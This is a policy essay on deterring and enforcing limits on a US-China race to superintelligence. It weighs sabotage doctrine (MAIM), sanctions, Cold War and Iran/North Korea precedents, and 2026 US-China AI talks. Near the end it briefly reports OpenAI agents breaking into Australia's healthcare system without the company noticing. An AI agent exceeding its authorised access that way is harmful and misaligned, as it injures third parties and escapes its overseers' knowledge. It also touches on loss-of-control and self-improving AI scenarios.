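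Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where the limit is. Wildeford and Delaney draw the opposite lesson from the same policy, because a Chinese leader who feared a nuclear response would hesitate to sabotage an American AI project, and American leaders would know it. The comparison is also weak because everyone would notice if a cyberattack blacked out the American power grid, but a foreign government might not notice that a laboratory had handed its research over to AI.

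Other critiques focus on this difficulty of seeing inside a rival's projects, including AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that the plan is circular. MAIM's proponents would use the threat of sabotage to make a rival accept inspections, but the government making the threat needs to know when the rival has crossed the red line, and it wants the inspections so that it can find out. It could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but Abecassis calls this blackmail and says states would have good reason to resist it.

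If AI advanced quickly, governments would be more likely to make mistakes because they would have to act on early and ambiguous evidence. Abecassis considers it plausible that self-improving AI would advance too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, such AI would take months or years to reach superintelligence.

### Delay and denial

Even if the evidence is clear and the rival acts, Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay an AI project but not end it, since developers can go back to saved versions of a model and work at several sites. In two series of tabletop exercises that he draws on, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other. Their projects slowed, but he never saw one stop. He acknowledges that this is a small sample, and players in a game don't face real bombs or voters.

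A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how effective the threat would have to be. Suppose that winning the race is worth 9 to a government, and that losing its project to sabotage costs it 1. Let *s* be the chance that the sabotage succeeds. If holding back costs the government nothing, it will hold back only if

9(1 − *s*) − *s* < 0,

which means that *s* must be above 90%. If the likely result of an attack is a few months' delay, the threat is nowhere near strong enough.

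Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all then at RAND, raised a harder problem. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a state loses essentially as much by halting a project as by having a rival disable it, because the programme is gone either way. In the example, holding back would then also mean a loss of 1. Even a government that gave itself only a 1% chance of success would do better to race, because its expected result would be 0.09 − 0.99 = −0.90 rather than −1.

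Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it doesn't stop a country determined to race. That country has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and if it carries on through repeated warnings, other governments learn how dangerous its intentions are. Hendrycks and Khoja's better argument is that deterrence can support an agreement, which would make MAIM more useful for enforcing a pause than as a substitute for one. A country that halts alone gives up its project and may still face a rival's superintelligence. If it halts under a deal, its rival halts too and both can keep using the models they have, so it loses less by halting and the threat doesn't have to be as strong.

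Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the RAND group's other objections. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. Each would watch the other with near paranoia, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja think their critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence creates. They are right that the fear would exist without the doctrine, but a government that announces it will attack on warning also gives its rival a reason to hide its work and prepare its own attack.

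In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum support some deterrence but warn that if good security makes AI projects very hard to sabotage covertly, only the more dangerous threat of missile attack will be left. In his later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney writes that someone who preferred MAIM to an American race might recommend that the United States build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. But security weak enough for a rival to watch a laboratory easily would also make it easier for criminals to steal a model.

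In his review, Delaney also estimates how likely MAIM is to slow AI by at least six months. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China will then take effective action, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down in response. Together, these give a probability of about 25%. His three estimates are personal judgements, and lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 15%. Even a 25% chance is too low to rely on, though anyone planning to race should take it seriously.

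Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that they prepare their societies to withstand what AI might do. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one country total control. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, and they want to avoid disrupting American progress. These plans could make war less likely, but they include no penalty for breaking a pacing agreement. If Mazarr is right about gradual progress, a mild penalty might be enough, because a state that cheated would gain only a little before others responded.

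### Whether a nuclear power would attack

The most extreme step in MAIM is an open attack on another nuclear power. Burdette and Demelash's RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), examines what might tempt a state to start a war to keep a rival from gaining power through AI, and applies those factors to AI that can match people at most mental work. Much depends on what leaders believe. Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI, sums up the paper as finding that AI could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

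Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could increase the danger. Attempts to slow AI face the same dilemma. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction will not attack a data centre, but they will not agree to a pause either. Anyone who persuades them of the danger also needs to offer them a workable agreement.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall and co-authors, argues that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself. The United States accepted such a risk in 1962 over missiles in Cuba. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that an attack would happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, an attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over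 a rival's apparently harmless research.

Katzke and Futerman describe how a government could persuade itself to attack. It would have to act before the superintelligence was finished, and it might believe that a limited, non-nuclear attack would lead only to a limited war. Having milder methods available could therefore make an attack more likely. They note that American advocates of racing have given other countries reason to worry. In 2024 Amodei wrote of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

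The missile crisis only partly supports this counter-argument. Kennedy risked war over weapons that would not have given Moscow a decisive advantage, so a leader might risk more to stop a rival from gaining one. But Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike, and the missiles were in Cuba, close to Florida, rather than on Soviet soil. Striking a data centre in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power's homeland.

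American decisions about China's first bomb are a closer precedent, and they point towards restraint. In 1963 Kennedy had an envoy sound out Khrushchev about acting against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964, a month before China's first test, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. However, the advisers thought the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb. A government that believed it could not tolerate a rival's superintelligence might decide to attack.

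States have attacked weaker countries' nuclear programmes. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and American aircraft joined in on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. The attacks damaged the programme and made what remained harder to monitor. An attack on AI sites could have the same effect if the people and the models survived.

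### Penalties without force

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, members would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions against a country working towards superintelligence. Depending on how serious the project was, they could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" it by other means. Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment would already limit what countries outside the agreement could build.

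This could work well against a third country. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and few governments could develop frontier AI if both cut off their chips and trade. It would work less well if one of the two broke the agreement, because the other would lose its main enforcement partner. Scher and his colleagues recognise that leaders might have to weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

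The United States would have stronger penalties to use against China than China would have against it. The United States could cut off China's supply of chips, which Goldstein and Salib also want to use as pressure to get a deal. China could restrict rare earths, which would hurt American industry but might not stop a training run quickly. Either country could resume its own development, but that threat is stronger when it comes from the leader. If the United States cheated while it was a year ahead, for example, China would retaliate by resuming development while already behind.

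David Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that governments, companies and the public agree in advance that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gain by doing so. The superintelligence itself would enforce this. If it shared human values and knew about the agreement, it could refuse to reward the people who had cheated to build it, or could punish them. Manheim thinks that wide publicity would put the principle into the system's training data, where its makers would find it very hard to hide.

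The penalty must be larger than the gain because a violator may expect to escape punishment. To deter a violator that expects punishment half the time, the penalty must be more than twice the gain, and for one that expects it one time in ten, more than ten times the gain. No ordinary sanction is large enough when the gain is world dominance, which is why Manheim looks to a superintelligence.

But a government that broke the agreement would be building the system meant to judge it, and a government confident enough to do that would probably expect the system to obey. Manheim replies that a system indifferent to broken promises would be untrustworthy, so building one would defeat its makers' purpose. That should worry a careful government, but such a government is less likely to cheat in the first place. The punishment would also come only after someone had built the superintelligence that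 the agreement was meant to prevent. Manheim acknowledges that the proposal is not enough to ensure safety and would shift incentives only somewhat. Adding it to a treaty would take little effort, so governments could include it without relying on it.

### Speed against the risk of war

The options differ most in how quickly they could stop a violation and how likely they are to start a war.

| Response to a violation | Speed | Credibility against the United States or China | Risk of escalation |
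|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council action | Months or years | Almost none, because of the veto | Low |
| Sanctions and chip restrictions | Weeks to impose, longer to have an effect | Moderate, and stronger against China | Moderate |
| Resuming one's own development | Days to decide, months to matter | High for the leader, lower for the country behind | Restarts the race |
| Sabotage, as in MAIM | Days or weeks, if prepared | Doubtful | High |
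| Open attack | Hours or days | Low, unless leaders think their survival is at stake | Extreme |
| Manheim's future punishment | Only after superintelligence exists | Low | Low |

The safest responses are slow, and only dangerous ones might work within days, so how much danger governments have to accept depends on breakout time. In the earlier example of 100,000 hidden chips, governments that discovered the site after four months would have more than five months left to protest, cut off the state's chip supply and threaten to resume their own work. After two years of algorithmic progress, the same training run would take only about a month and would finish before they discovered the site. A government that did learn of it in time could try little except sabotage or an attack.

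Abecassis would therefore draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Foreign governments can see a chip factory or a large data centre more easily than they can judge what an AI system can do. Countries would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits, and the two leaders would have to accept limits while the danger still looked remote. But a violation would start with the construction of a factory or data centre, so other governments could spend months arguing about it before anyone had to consider force.

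## Turning an emergency deal into a lasting one

Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the missile crisis with letters and a private promise rather than a treaty, and their deal removed weapons only from Cuba and Turkey. Wildeford's three-month interim AI deal would have to do more, because it is meant to lead to a lasting one. His plan seems more plausible if the crisis caused the arms control agreements that followed it.

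### What the crisis contributed

Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former intelligence chief at the US Department of Energy, writes in NTI's *Ask the Experts* that the near miss left both superpowers determined to restrain the arms race and that they "lost no time". He lists the hotline and the test ban of 1963, the NPT, and the Moscow summit of 1972. Work on some of these agreements began before the crisis, and the summit took place almost ten years after it.

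The crisis had the clearest effect on the hotline. In October 1962, urgent letters between the leaders took hours to arrive, and the Soviet ambassador gave his telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. Schelling and others had already suggested a direct link, and in April 1962 the United States included faster communication between leaders in a disarmament proposal, but nobody had treated it as urgent. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963, and the link, a pair of teleprinters, began working that August.

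The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off towards the Egyptian coast to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying. His message removed one possible reason for using weapons, although it did not limit anyone's arsenal.

The crisis did much less for the NPT, which grew out of Ireland's 1958 proposal and made little progress until China tested a bomb.

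The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements (SALT I) don't fit Mowatt-Larssen's claim well. In January 1964 Johnson proposed a freeze on strategic missiles, but the Soviet Union, which was far behind and building fast, refused. In October 1962 it had only a few dozen missiles on its own soil that could reach the United States, and by 1972 it had about 1,500. The crisis contributed to this build-up. While negotiating the withdrawal from Cuba, Kuznetsov told his American counterpart, John McCloy, that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviets again. Some of the missile programmes had started before the crisis, so it doesn't explain the whole build-up.

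Talks on arms limits began in November 1969, after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia had delayed them by more than a year. By then the Soviet Union had almost caught up with the United States, and satellites could count launchers. If the crisis led to SALT I, it did so partly by provoking the Soviet Union into building the missiles that the agreement then capped. A Chinese government that accepted an AI deal under threat might also comply while it built up the means to resist the next threat.

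| Agreement | Under way before October 1962 | What the crisis added | What else made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Several proposals | Urgency | Low cost to both sides |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Five years of public pressure and four of talks | Leaders more willing to compromise | Leaving out underground tests |
| NPT, 1968 | Irish proposal and UN resolution | Probably little | China's bomb and a compromise over West Germany |
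| SALT I, 1972 | No negotiations on these limits | A Soviet drive to catch up | Rough parity and satellites |

### The test ban of 1963

American, British and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since October 1958, but they kept disagreeing about underground tests. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish a small test from a natural tremor, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Soviet officials saw these visits as a cover for spying.

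On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before Kennedy learned of the missiles, the United States and Britain offered two draft treaties. One would have banned all nuclear tests and required inspections. The other would have banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and required no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both, but a year later it signed a treaty very close to the second.

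The crisis made both leaders keener on a test ban but did not resolve their dispute about inspections. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered to allow two or three inspections a year. The Americans had been asking for eight to ten and came down to seven. Khrushchev felt cheated because he believed an American negotiator had indicated that about three would be enough. The two leaders could not agree on a number, even in the months when they had most reason to fear another confrontation.

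They avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Kennedy announced new talks in a conciliatory speech on 10 June 1963, and on 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept the narrower ban. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled a text ten days later. The treaty took effect in October, after the US Senate approved it by 80 to 19.

Each government could check this treaty with equipment it already had. An explosion in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away. The U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace on the worst day of the crisis was on a flight to collect such debris. Both superpowers had also just finished large series of atmospheric tests, so they gave up less by stopping. Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him a further motive. China was developing a bomb and had sent a delegation to Moscow that month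 to argue with him.

The 1963 treaty offers a third model for AI, alongside the missile crisis and the NPT. It was negotiated quickly, as Wildeford thinks an AI deal must be, but it was also a written treaty that the Senate approved. This was possible because the negotiators limited it to what they could already verify. They also started with a draft and years of technical work, so the ten days of negotiation understate how long such a treaty takes from the beginning.

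The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had frightened the public, but it did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign; France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996 and has still not taken effect. Settling the easy part first may have removed much of the pressure for a full ban.

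An AI treaty on this model might ban two activities that are easy to detect, building data centres above a certain size, which satellites can see, and publishing the most capable open-weight models. It would not cover small hidden sites or research on algorithms, so companies would have a reason to put more effort into both, much as the weapons laboratories moved their tests underground. That would be acceptable if the treaty's purpose were to keep hacking tools away from criminals. But the treaty would be a poor defence against recursive self-improvement, because the dangerous system could come from work it did not cover.

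### First steps with North Korea and Iran

Governments have also signed nuclear deals that they openly treated as first steps. One was the Agreed Framework, the 1994 freeze on North Korea's plutonium production. The United States promised North Korea 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two reactors, with the oil to arrive well before the reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at the frozen plants, so the US government always knew that the freeze was holding.

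The framework postponed the question that had started the dispute: how much plutonium North Korea had already separated. Inspectors would be able to answer it only once the new reactors were well advanced, and the reactors never got that far. Republicans hostile to the deal won control of Congress weeks after the signing, and oil deliveries often arrived late. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, although one was originally due to be finished in 2003. Meanwhile, North Korea had been acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, which the inspectors at the plutonium plants could not see.

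After the collapse, North Korea extracted plutonium from fuel that had been stored under the freeze, and soon had enough for several bombs. But two larger reactors it had been building in 1994 had decayed so badly that it never finished them. They could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. The framework failed as a first step but left North Korea with a much smaller arsenal than it might have had.

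The interim accord with Iran did lead to a fuller agreement. A few American and Iranian officials prepared it in secret talks in Oman, and six powers signed it with Iran in November 2013. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, got rid of its more highly enriched stock and let inspectors into its main enrichment plants every day. In return it received about $7 billion in sanctions relief, much of it in instalments. The interim accord was four pages long, while the final agreement of July 2015 was 159, including annexes.

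This is close to the sequence Wildeford wants, in which a small group makes a short deal that gives experts time to write a long one. But the negotiators had allowed six months for the second stage and had to extend the deadline repeatedly, so the interim limits were in force for two years before the final agreement replaced them. If a three-month AI deal lasted that long, the violator with 100,000 hidden chips in the earlier example would finish its 292-day run more than a year before the fuller agreement took over. Unlike a freeze on centrifuges, a freeze on compute also gets steadily weaker during negotiations because algorithms improve.

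The instalments helped the Iranian accord survive these delays, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose two governments each make ten concessions, one per round, and each concession takes 0.6 from the giver and is worth 1 to the other side. A government that withholds a concession keeps 0.6, but the exchange ends and it loses a net gain of 0.4 in every later round. In the first round it would keep 0.6 and lose 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, so it keeps its word. In the ninth it would keep 0.6 and lose only 0.4, so it would gain by withholding.

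If a deal is due to end after ten rounds, both governments can foresee that they will have little reason to cooperate in the last one. Their cooperation may then break down well before the ninth round unless they expect to keep gaining from the relationship after the tenth. Iran complied with the 2013 interim nuclear accord partly because the sanctions it most wanted removed were still in place. Under the 1994 deal with North Korea, the largest reward was always years away, and by 2002 neither side had much reason to believe it would come.

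Even a final agreement can lose support at home. Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. He objected that some limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than before the deal.

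The Senate never approved the Agreed Framework or the Iran deal as a treaty, which made both easier for a new president to abandon. Senate approval would help an AI agreement last but could not guarantee its survival. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty on missile defences by 88 votes to 2, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it thirty years later.

The other half of SALT I was also an interim deal, which froze the number of missile launchers for five years while negotiators worked on a permanent treaty. The negotiations took seven years, and the Senate never approved the resulting treaty. Both governments still observed the interim limits after they expired in 1977, because each could count the other's launchers and neither wanted to restart the race to build more. But the limits did not cover warheads, and the number on American strategic weapons more than doubled during the 1970s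 as each missile came to carry several. An interim AI deal that capped the number of chips but not their performance would leave a similar gap.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials have started with communication. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an AI incident alert system. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China had accepted the proposal by the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week.

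Both governments recorded the result in separate statements. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The list also covers tariffs and the loan of two giant pandas. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

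The White House published nearly the same commitments but called the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese list says "AI" throughout. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use that name. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, not just for systems far beyond human ability, so the difference does little harm in a press statement. But in an agreement to limit superintelligence, the different terms could leave the parties disagreeing about what they had limited.

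The summit did not slow AI development. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on a speech Bessent gave on 10 November. In the speech, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That could be useful later, because governments that test models the same way would more easily agree on which ones are dangerous.

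Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne quotes him describing the commitment in three ways. He first applied it to "any military decisions", then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally said that no major operation should be launched "without a human being involved". The first version would cover a missile defence system that fires automatically at incoming rockets, but the other two might not. An officer who had only ten seconds to approve a list of targets would still count as "involved".

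The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel. Xi's words could apply to an out-of-control AI system in a laboratory as well as to a weapon, but they describe what the countries should do rather than a new promise.

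Bessent's account is still believable, because Chinese officials have worried about military AI for years. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of "strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts. She also notes that Xi and President Biden affirmed in 2024 the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding would extend that idea to conventional operations.

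Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI seems to exist only in officials' statements. Two days after the meeting, Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* that neither government had released a joint text or explained how it would enforce the commitment. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, also found no explanation of how the agreement would work.

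| Commitment | Where it appears | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' September statements | Whether officials meet |
| Incident channel | Both governments' September statements | Whether it exists, and sometimes whether anyone used it |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's November speech | Very little, unless they publish the methods |
| Humans involved in major military action | Bessent's interview, with a broader remark by Xi | Almost nothing |

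The military commitment would be hard to check even with a signed text. A drone looks the same whether an officer or a program chose its target, and software can switch from one to the other in seconds. NTI reports that in war games described by Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, many players automated their command systems or delegated authority in advance after discovering that hackers might be able to disable their nuclear forces. The games suggest that governments might be most tempted to break a promise to keep humans involved during a crisis, which is when the promise is meant to reduce the danger.

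### Confidence-building and limits

Erica Lonergan describes the September agreements as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She says they are not arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement and would neither restrain AI development nor change the balance of power. Her description fits the channel, the dialogue and the Shenzhen understanding.

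Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability between China and the United States "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). That could matter if relations between the leaders soured. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to avoid dangerous manoeuvres at sea, and their officers kept meeting every year to review incidents, even when relations were bad.

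The Cold War record doesn't show that measures like the hotline grow into limits by themselves. The 1963 hotline preceded the test ban, but the ban came about because Khrushchev accepted a narrower treaty. SALT I had to wait until the Soviet Union had built more missiles and the United States had satellites that could count them. Regular contact can prepare officials to move quickly once their leaders want a limit. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for establishing that contact in advance.

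Trump's position leaves some room for a limit agreed between the two countries. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting he rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, according to Faisal, Trump said he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He seems to object more to an AI version of the NPT than to a private bargain with one other leader. But he has not said what the guardrails would restrict, and so far nothing in them requires either country to develop AI more slowly.

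### What an incident channel would need

The channel is the most concrete of the 2026 measures, but officials have published few details about it. Berkowitz could not find out which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In November, Bessent gave no starting date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements also left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

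Staffing matters because China has sometimes left American calls unanswered. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach officials in Beijing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders may use silence to show anger or to gain time while they work out what happened. An AI channel would be more reliable if technical staff on both sides used it every week for small matters, because answering it would then not be a political decision.

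Within months of the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed on rules for reporting nuclear accidents. After the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until monitors in Sweden had picked up the radiation. That September governments adopted a convention that obliges a country to report any accident that could spread dangerous radiation abroad. The report must include the time, place and likely cause of the accident. The convention took effect in October, six months after the explosion.

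The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is an encouraging precedent for a quick and narrow agreement on AI. It bound governments to a definite duty without asking any of them to give up a reactor. But radiation makes a large nuclear accident hard to hide for long, while the victim of an AI intrusion may notice the damage and still not know which company's agents caused it, or that AI was involved at all.

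A government can also warn others only about incidents it knows of. Australia was warned of the break-in at its healthcare system about three months late, largely because OpenAI had not noticed what its agents had done. If the target had been a Chinese hospital network, a warning sent through even a well-run channel could have been almost as late. Washington would first have to require American companies to look for such incidents and report them within hours or days, and Beijing would have to require the same of Chinese companies.

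Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree on a list of incidents that each government must report and a deadline for the first call. Neither government would have to slow its laboratories or admit an inspector. A victim that discovered an intrusion by itself could compare the date of the intrusion with the date of the warning.
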